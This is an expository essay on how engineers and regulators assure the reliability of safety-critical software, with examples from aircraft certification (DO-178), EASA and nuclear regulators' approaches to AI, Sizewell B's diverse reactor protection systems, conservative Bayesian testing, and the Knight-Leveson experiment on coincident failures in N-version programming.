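Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculate how a prior changes the amount of road testing a self-driving car needs. Human drivers in the United States had about one fatality per 92 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. If the assessors are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, the requirement falls to 69 million miles.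 If they are only 10% confident, it rises to 476 million, because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 90% of their belief.

The strong prior usefully makes the test four times shorter, but that is not enough to make a million-year test practical. The prior also assumes 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, which is a bold claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from simple safety subsystems that bring the car to a stop, since engineers can verify those by conventional methods.

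### What certification does instead

Aircraft certification starts from the whole aircraft. Engineers consider each function, such as measuring fuel or moving the rudder, and ask what would happen to the flight if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They then grade the failure by its worst consequence and set a maximum probability for it. For hardware, they can estimate the probability from data on how often components break. Regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on one extremely reliable component, which is why critical systems on airliners have redundancy.

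The industry's guidelines for airborne software, however, known as DO-178, do not ask developers to estimate the probability that errors remain. The committee that wrote them looked for ways to do this and decided that no existing method was trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini quote this conclusion and argue that regulators want a very low failure probability that nobody can prove, so certification relies on another method that is also insufficient.

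The aircraft software standard DO-178 requires more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. Its 1992 edition, DO-178B, sets objectives for each level of severity, such as documenting the requirements, tracing every requirement to the code and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise.

| Software level | Worst consequence of a failure | Associated rate per flight hour | Objectives |
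|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 65 |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 57 |
| D | Minor | 10^-3 | 28 |

The additional objective at Level A concerns testing. Suppose a program deploys the engines' reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At Level B, the tests must include a case where the combined condition is true and one where it is false. At Level A, they must also show that each half of the condition can change the result by itself. This is a good way to find coding mistakes, but the test inputs are not a sample of those that occur in flight, so passing gives no estimate of a failure rate.

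Designers also often pair a complex program with a much simpler one that monitors it and intervenes if something looks unsafe. Industry guidelines suggest that a Level C program with a Level A monitor can together serve as a Level A system. This puts most of the rigour into the monitor, which is small enough to make that rigour practical.

Monitors can fail too. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two computers monitored and controlled its fuel. Each consisted of a pair that checked each other, plus a backup, for six-fold redundancy. The computers compared their condition, and the healthier one sent its output to the rest of the aircraft. On this flight both had faults, and the comparison picked the one that could no longer send any output. The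 backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed.

The crew found that some tanks were critically low on fuel, declared an emergency and landed safely at Amsterdam. They caught a failure that all six layers had missed, but only after the first clear sign came from the engines. Rushby uses the incident as an example of software that is correct but imperfect, because it followed requirements that were wrong. He also lists a 1997 incident in which an Airbus A300's cockpit displays restarted while the crew was recovering from a loss of control. In that case the monitor made the opposite error by intervening when it should have left the displays alone.

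### Whether rigour measures reliability

The obvious objection to this scheme is that the number of objectives met does not measure how often the software fails. Rushby asks why the eight objectives added between Level C and Level B should make failures a hundred times rarer, and why one more kind of testing should make them a hundred times rarer again.

His answer builds on an idea of Bev Littlewood's. Rigorous development is an attempt to make software perfect. An assessor can estimate the probability that the attempt succeeded, and more rigour should make that probability higher. Perfect software never fails, so

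P(failure) = P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect).

This connects rigour to reliability, but it doesn't supply the numbers. By 2013 Rushby knew of no airliner crash caused by software, and airliners had flown enough hours to support a failure rate below 10^-7 per hour and perhaps 10^-8. He offers two sets of numbers that could explain this. DO-178B may have achieved it alone, by making the probability of imperfection that small. Or its rigour may have reduced the probability of imperfection only to about 10^-4, and the manufacturers' extensive testing of complete aircraft, for which they claim no credit in certification, may have contributed the other factor of 10^-3. Rushby says he does not know which is true. Both explain the record after the fact, whereas a regulator has to decide before the aircraft enters service.

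The record has since worsened. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had not classed a malfunction of this software as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. The crews, who faced several alarms at once, could not supervise the software as well as the safety analysis had assumed.

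This fits a pattern Rushby had already noted. In every aircraft incident he knew of that involved software, the root cause was flawed requirements, not a coding defect. The objection is therefore right that rigour does not measure reliability. But the record suggests that rigour is good at making the code match the requirements, which is its direct aim. It offers much less protection when the requirements are wrong.

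### Formal proof

A mathematical proof seems to offer a way to avoid the million years of testing, because it can cover every possible input at once. In formal verification, engineers specify precisely what a program must do and describe the program mathematically. They then construct a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and a computer checks every step.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that the set of such problems was "now empty". By 2009 Rushby could cite research projects that had verified whole stacks of software and hardware. Researchers had also proved the soundness of the core of HOL Light, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs, though that core is only about 400 lines long. But Rushby wrote that most applications still had to rely on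 informal evidence about the platforms they run on.

A proof establishes only a specific property of a program. If engineers prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, they rule out a whole class of failures that attackers exploit. No practical amount of testing could do the same, but the proof does not show that the program computes the right answer.

Littlewood and Strigini saw that better proof techniques do not close the gap between a formal description and the real product. Rushby, who has spent much of his career on formal verification, considers this the main danger. He ranks a faulty proof checker a distant third, after mistakes in writing the specification and gaps between the verified description and the running code. Researchers who used software tools to analyse a number of specifications written in a formal language called Z, some of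 them of industrial importance, found flaws in most of them.

Engineers can at least specify that a program must never read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and they can check by arithmetic whether a given address lies inside that range. "Recognise the danger" has no such definition. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists, among the uses of machine learning in aviation, detecting from camera images things on the runway that should not be there. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show an aircraft on a runway in rain at dusk. If somebody could, developers could program that rule directly and would have little need for machine learning. In place of a specification, they use labelled examples, which cover only situations that someone thought to collect.

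Engineers can prove narrower properties of a neural network, for instance that slightly brightening a particular image will not change its answer. But a network that misses the aircraft in both versions of the image also has this property. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers still lack the ability to prove a machine-learning design correct despite intense research, so they look to simple safety subsystems instead. Such subsystems only partly solve the problem for a monitoring system. A simple backup needs a simple sign of danger, such as a radar distance below a threshold, and people often turn to machine learning because no such sign exists.

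### What European regulators propose for machine learning

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies much the same problem. Systems that learn lack the engineering principles that guide a traditional design process. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that developers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into more detailed ones, as they do with conventional software. The DO-178 method consists largely of tracing requirements down to the code, so there is much less for it to trace in a learned system.

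EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the part of the EU AI Act that covers risk management, human oversight and accuracy. EASA says the proposal is meant to maintain the current level of safety and to start with the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, but could later be extended to others. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it also encourages controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, and that a second proposal was due in 2026. The second proposal is to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

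The restrictions are probably the most important parts of the first proposal. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would initially limit how critical a function an AI system may perform. In effect, this keeps machine learning out of functions where the 10^-9 target applies, so nobody has to make the unsupportable claim that a machine-learning system meets it. EASA would also forbid safety-related systems from continuing to learn in operation. Developers would train each new version offline and introduce it through a documented change process, so that each version at least stays the same while evidence about it accumulates.

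EASA wants what it calls learning assurance in place of tracing requirements to code. A developer must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. The two datasets must be independent of each other. Once the system is in service, the operator must track measurable performance indicators and detect when they drift. These proposals rightly focus on the operational profile, but they leave much of the method open. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the system's use into evidence about the learned component. For example, a developer can list rain, dusk and snow as operating conditions and still have no way to show that the list is complete, or that the images cover the combinations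 that matter.

The agency classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Proposed Issue 03 of the agency's AI concept paper, a draft released in June 2026, covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Approval of Level 3 systems may be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve even Level 2 systems before 2035.

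The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would prefer to stop well before Level 3. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA's conference paper also says that people need a clear role, but warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", since they may trust the system too much or too little. The paper suggests that authorities ask every applicant whether people can realistically perform the role expected of them in abnormal as well as normal operations. Authorities could usefully have asked this about Boeing's assumption of how pilots would react.

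## Reactor protection at Sizewell B: a modest target and a second system

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, began generating electricity in 1995. Its designers, like the makers of airliners, wanted to use software to prevent accidents that could kill many people. They set a modest reliability target for the software, rather than one that no test could confirm, such as the 10^-9 target for aircraft. They added a second, much simpler system that could also shut the reactor down.

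A reactor protection system is a monitoring system that acts on its own alarms. It compares measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow with fixed limits, and stops the nuclear reaction when a measurement goes outside its limit, which engineers call tripping the reactor. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes two such systems at the plant, a primary system that runs on computers and a secondary system that does not. Both trip the reactor and start its other safety equipment automatically.

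Each system has four redundant channels and acts when at least two of them call for it. This rule balances missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose that each channel misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, independently of the others. If one channel were enough to trip the reactor, it would trip falsely on about 3.9% of days. If all four had to agree, the system would miss about 3.9% of dangers. Requiring two reduces false trips to about 0.06% of days and misses to about 0.0004% of dangers. Assuming that channels fail independently is reasonable for broken parts, but not for a software fault that all four share.

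The design depends very little on operators when danger arises, because the reactor trips without anyone having to notice an alarm or agree with it. People contributed mainly by checking the software before the plant started.

### What the plant required

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why the primary system had a modest target. It contains about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10^-3. The secondary system does much less and uses no software.

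The plant as a whole needed much higher reliability. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the combined requirement for the two systems as 10^-7, typically made up of 10^-3 for the primary and 10^-4 for the secondary.

In October 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, the inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype to finished product. The independent assessors used different methods from the supplier's where they could. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an earlier edition of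 the guide, mentions tests on the running system and MALPAS, a tool that analyses code without running it.

In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official study group, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) observed that it had often proved difficult and expensive to show, at the time of licensing, that software would be dependable enough. They concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should not require more. They also asked the organisations involved in licensing Sizewell B to record the experience while people still remembered it.

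### The best claim for one computer system

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, considers 10^-4 the best pfd that can be justified for any single computer-based safety system. Its 2008 guidance had the same limit, and both that edition and the current one allow for a better figure if software engineering improves enough to support it. The current edition, Issue 7, dates from December 2023, made no technical changes to the previous one, and is due for review in December 2026.

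A company must justify even that figure. Without a sufficiently robust justification, ONR limits the claim for a computer-based system to a pfd of about 0.3, so the rest of the plant's safety case must assume that the system may fail nearly one time in three. To claim more, the company must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent specialists have examined the finished product. If those specialists find a significant number of faults, the company must correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, re-examine how the developers produced the software, and repeat enough of the independent checks.

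The guide also limits how strong a claim can be built from several weak ones. Four minor systems with a pfd of 0.3 each would have a combined pfd of about 0.008 if they failed independently. ONR tells inspectors to accept a combined pfd no lower than about 0.1 for all such systems in one accident sequence, because it is hard to tell whether their software would fail at the same time. Inspectors should also reject any claim that a system's self-checks detect 100% of hardware faults.

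The limit of 10^-4 is a judgement, rounded to a power of ten, about what testing can show. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can feasibly provide strong evidence for values down to about 10^-4, and Rushby had given the same practical limit in 2009. A regulator who accepted smaller numbers would be relying mostly on opinions about how well the developers had worked.

### How many tests, and how to run them

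The zero-failure bound requires ln 0.01 / ln(1 − 10^-4) = 46,050 demands without a failure to support a pfd of 10^-4 at 99% confidence, which ONR rounds to about 46,000. The guide also allows 50% confidence when analysts want a best estimate for a risk model of the whole plant. That level takes about 7,000 tests.

| Target pfd | Tests for 50% confidence | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
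| 10^-2 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10^-3 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10^-4 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10^-7 | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million |

If each test takes a minute, 46,050 tests take 32 days, which is feasible for a company building a reactor. Demonstrating 10^-7 directly would take about 88 years.

In statistical testing, engineers first write down the operational profile, then generate random demands from it. Each test must start with the system in the same state, so that no result depends on the one before. The engineers also need an oracle, which is a reliable way to decide whether each response was right. ONR warns that an oracle can be difficult to build, and that much of the effort goes into specifying the mix of tests and building the equipment to run them.

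*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how the energy company EDF does this at its British nuclear stations. To test a new controller that releases steam pressure, engineers simulated the plant and varied quantities such as the starting pressure and how fast the pressure rose. Their oracle compared the controller's responses with those of a model and of the obsolete controller it was replacing. The tests revealed that the engineers had set up the new controller wrongly because they lacked information about its internal workings. After they corrected the settings, it passed every test.

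Another of Kuball's cases is a monitoring system. Strain gauges feed a detector that should raise an alarm if the strain changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds, and a second device displays the alarm. EDF could not run thousands of tests on the whole chain, so it ran about 3,000 on each device separately. Some tests included a broken wire or a power cut.

The detector missed some changes that were only slightly above the limit because an undocumented feature rounded the seven-second interval down to five. A strain that rises steadily by 65 units in seven seconds rises by only about 46 in five, so a detector measuring over five seconds would miss it. The engineers changed the settings to allow for the rounding and ran new tests, with no failures. They also found that the display device took longer than expected to restart after a power cut, and added this to the operating instructions.

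After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 99% bound is about 0.0015 for each device, or 0.003 for the two in sequence. The target for the two together was 0.01, so the tests were more than sufficient, provided that their simplified patterns of strain resembled real ones. A similar exercise on relays that protect electric motors cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, including delays from the pandemic. EDF sought a pfd of only 10^-2 for those relays, which takes a hundredth as many tests as 10^-4.

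### Doubts about the tests

The figure of 46,050 assumes that the tests are independent and that the oracle detects every failure. An assessor may believe both assumptions without being certain of them, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include that doubt in the result.

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of values the pfd might have. Few people can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

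Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident before testing that the pfd is 10^-5 or better, and who wants to know whether it is better than 10^-4. The assessor has no view about how to spread the other 25%. In the worst case, all of it lies just above 10^-4, because a system that narrowly misses the target is the unacceptable system most likely to pass the tests. The 75% lies at exactly 10^-5, the worst value that the stated belief allows. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below 10^-4 is therefore

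0.75 × (1 − 10^-5)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 10^-5)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 10^-4)^n].

This reaches 99% after about 39,000 tests. The favourable prior saves some testing, but not much.

Suppose the assessor also sees a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, so that successes tend to follow successes. The correlation could be of any strength. In the worst case, every test repeats the result of the first. A system with a pfd just above 10^-4 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, as Salako and Zhao point out in a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The table shows how this small doubt changes the assessor's confidence.

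| Tests without a failure | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

When this doubt is included, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, even though the system has never failed. Even a good system with a pfd of 10^-5 has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. A run that long without a failure is more likely to come from tests that were unlikely to reveal failures, because the demands may have been easier than real ones or the oracle may have missed failures.

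As a result, a few failures can sometimes support more confidence than none. Salako and Zhao found this for self-driving cars, where an isolated failure rules out the possibility that every mile repeats the first. The early failures in EDF's alarm tests helped in a similar way by showing that the oracle could recognise a miss.

A fair objection is that nobody believes 46,000 tests all repeat the first. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, accept that a worst-case prior does not describe the assessor's actual beliefs. It gives the most critical reading of the evidence that those beliefs permit. They add that the worst case depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious about whether the pfd is below 10^-4 may not be cautious about whether the system will survive its next thousand demands. The method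 is probably most useful for warning assessors where to direct their effort. An assessor whose confidence has stopped rising should stop adding tests and check the oracle and the operational profile instead.

The result is also different for a system that may have no faults at all. If the assessor is 70% confident that the system is fault-free and has the same 5% doubt about the tests, confidence rises towards a limit of about 93% and never falls. A fault-free system passes every test, so a long run of passes is no longer suspicious.

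### A second system that may be perfect

Two systems that each have a pfd of 10^-3 do not generally make a pair with a pfd of 10^-6. Some demands are harder than others, so when one complex program fails, the other is more likely than usual to fail too. Littlewood and colleagues called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they rest on complete independence between software systems.

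Littlewood helped with the difficult assessment of Sizewell B in the early 1990s, and the experience prompted a different argument about pairs in which one system is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system A and the simple one B. They consider the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B is imperfect. They call B "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is used. The argument has four steps.

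1. Either system can trip the reactor, so the pair fails only if both fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's perfection is a fixed property of its whole design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that A has failed on a particular demand does not make B any more likely to be imperfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

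If A has a pfd of 10^-3 and B has a 10^-4 probability of being imperfect, the pair has a pfd of at most 10^-7. We could not multiply the two numbers this way if B's were also a pfd, because A's failure suggests that the demand is a hard one, which would make B more likely to fail on it.

Sizewell B's safety case relied on the secondary system being simple hardware and treated 10^-4 as that system's pfd, rather than using this argument. The later argument gives a clearer reason why simplicity matters, since perfection is plausible only for a simple system. If B fails one test, or an analyst finds one fault that could cause a critical failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and, in Littlewood and Rushby's view, the developers must replace the whole system.

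Nobody knows the two probabilities, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the plant, and so trust B less as well. Suppose the developers are equally likely to have understood the plant well or badly. If they understood it well, A's pfd is 0.0001 and B's chance of imperfection is 0.001. If they understood it badly, both numbers are 19 times higher. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 0.00001. But the product averaged over the two cases is 0.000018, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by almost half.

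Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for the chance that both systems share a serious mistake, such as a wrong requirement. The bound becomes roughly C plus the product. They suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value for C, following a limit recommended in British nuclear regulation for common-cause faults.

With C at 10^-5, the bound for the Sizewell B pair is about 1.01 × 10^-5, a hundred times the required 10^-7, and shared mistakes account for 99% of it. Reducing B's chance of imperfection from one in 100 to one in 10,000 lowers the total by only about 1%. A claim of 10^-7 therefore depends on the belief that the two systems almost never share a mistake, which testing each system separately cannot establish.

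In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the problem of linked beliefs. They also relax the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a pfd so small that it makes no practical difference. Quasi-perfection is easier to believe in than absolute perfection, but the assessor still needs evidence for it.

A second system also makes false trips more likely, because either system can trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. A false trip is much less serious than a missed one, but ONR treats spurious actions as possible starting points for accidents.

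ONR's current position is close to the one it took at Sizewell B. It regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question "despite significant research". Where a plant needs a pfd below 10^-4 to prevent a large release of radioactive material, ONR expects the second line of protection to be a simple hardware system. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, after an independent study of everything that could make them fail together.

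### What nuclear regulators say about AI

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States have applied similar thinking to AI in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), which is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. They say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. If ONR's general rule for computer-based systems applies, a company could probably claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.3 for such a component.

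They conclude that safety may have to come from the design of the system around the AI. An operator could run the simplest possible conventional technology alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. Conventional software could also restrict the AI's output to a safe range, so that even a badly wrong answer does little damage. In some uses, the consequences of failure may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify. In others, the benefits outweigh the risks, as when a robot takes over work that exposes people to radiation and is very unlikely to damage the container around the material.

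In one of their examples, an AI system advises on the turbines, far from the reactor itself. It studies their maintenance records and recommends doing less maintenance. If the advice is poor, the turbines shut down more often, and each shutdown can trip the reactor. The protection system's pfd stays the same, but the system faces more demands. If demands double from two a year to four, the expected number of protection failures also doubles.

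The regulators are also cautious about relying on operators to catch the AI's mistakes. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and see when it malfunctions, or compare one instrument with another. With an AI system, they often cannot tell how the output follows from the inputs. They may distrust it and second-guess everything it does, or they may stop checking it because it is usually right, in which case "the human is no longer an effective backup". This problem doesn't arise at the moment of danger at Sizewell B, because the reactor trips without operator action, but it would arise with an AI adviser in the control room.

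The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has since applied the question to a specific design. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technologists examined a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. They saw real value in detecting problems earlier, but found the technology still difficult to justify. For uses with serious consequences, they judged that being able to explain the AI's output was not enough. They wanted several different barriers, and suggested either checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI to supplement a conventional analysis that the plant already carries out.

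Simple physical models can catch some of the AI's errors. If the AI reports a leak, for example, a model can expose a false alarm by comparing the water entering a circuit with the water leaving it. But a check that runs only when the AI reports something cannot catch a fault the AI misses. To catch those faults, the checks must monitor the plant continuously and raise their own alarms, as the protection systems at Sizewell B do. If the AI only adds earlier warnings to such a system, it can miss a fault without making the plant less safe than before, as long as people do not relax other precautions because of the AI.

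The participants also considered using the AI's monitoring to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, which could save money. If the AI missed a problem, there would then be less margin before an accident, and the safety case would depend on a failure probability that nobody can yet estimate. The participants insisted most firmly on diverse and redundant barriers for this use.

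## The 27-version experiment: when redundant programs fail together

The two protection systems at Sizewell B are diverse because only one runs on software. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed a more general way to get diversity, which they called N-version programming. Several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter, usually a small program itself, compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer.

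If the versions fail independently, voting greatly reduces the chance of failure. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 10^12. A system that runs once a second for an hour then has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that this chance is between zero and about 1%.

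Supporters also hoped to save money. If voting made the system reliable, each version could be less reliable and need less testing. Developers could even test the versions by comparing their answers, because two separately written programs that gave the same answer would presumably both be right. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### One million simulated radar readings

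*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the first large experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. The monitoring task was a simple anti-missile program that originally came from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then determines whether the echoes come from a threat and whether to launch an interceptor.

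Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other and answered their questions by email. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases. The set was different for each program because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

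Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. For each input, a version had to produce 241 intermediate and final results, and a single discrepancy counted as a failure. They estimate that a million such unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real operation.

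The programs were individually very reliable, but they often failed on the same inputs. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs, out of one million |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on about 126. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. The discrepancy is proportionally much larger for three or more versions, which failed together on 704 inputs when fewer than one would be expected under independence.

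Some programs failed almost only on inputs where another program also failed. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in California, failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together on even one input.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute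 both faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of mathematics, since the specification was clear. Programmers with the same gap can make the same mistake even if they are not allowed to talk to each other.

### The dispute over the students' programs

Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

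The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually. Avižienis argued that a rigorous version of the method would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than those in any UCLA experiment with published figures. They conceded that one comparison might be unfair, because UCLA may have chosen difficult test cases. They added that UCLA had also used students.

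The critics considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that critical software needs more, but the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests only screened out programs unsuitable for the experiment. In a later study of eight programs, Leveson and a colleague had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Testers may well overlook the same cases as programmers do.

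The critics also said the task was too small to allow diversity. The shortest program that met the specification was only a few hundred lines long, while UCLA's flight-control task took over a thousand. Knight and Leveson considered both tiny by industrial standards. They added that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less freedom to differ.

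UCLA's strongest evidence was that only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 that its teams removed before accepting their programs. But a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs for the same input. Knight and Leveson had seen this in their own data, where faults in unrelated parts of two programs caused failures on the same inputs. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested whether its programs failed independently.

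A NASA experiment did test for independence. Four universities produced 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. On 921,000 inputs, the programs again failed together too often to be independent. This largely settles the narrow question in Knight and Leveson's favour, but both experiments used small programs, so they don't establish how large the effect would be among professional programmers working on large systems. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they studied.

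### Why isolation does not produce independence

Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), had already worked out a general explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They consider all the programmers who might write a version, and define θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

Suppose that two programmers from this population work in complete isolation. On a particular input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, we average this over the operational profile:

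P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would predict the square of the average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, so it is positive unless every input is equally hard. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, as they almost always are, isolated teams will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts.

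For example, suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them. On the other 1%, each program has a 10% chance of failing. The average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. In fact, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times as often. The variance in failure probability across inputs accounts for 0.000099 of that. Once one program has failed, we know the input is hard, and the chance that the other has also failed rises from 0.1% to 10%.

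Voting among three such programs fails on about 28 inputs in 100,000, compared with 100 for a single program. This reduces the failure rate by a factor of between three and four. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 300.

Eckhardt and Lee consider a more gradual case, where difficulty takes several values up to 10% and a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. To bring the system's failure probability below 10^-9, a designer would need five versions if versions failed independently, but 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also find cases where voting does harm. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a vote of three versions gets it wrong 65% of the time, and adding more versions raises that percentage.

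Nobody can use the formula to predict the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ would take many programs written for the same task. But it explains why assessors can't simply multiply the failure rates of two complex programs, no matter how separately the teams worked.

### Making the versions differ on purpose

The variance result applies when all the programmers come from the same population and work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

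P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

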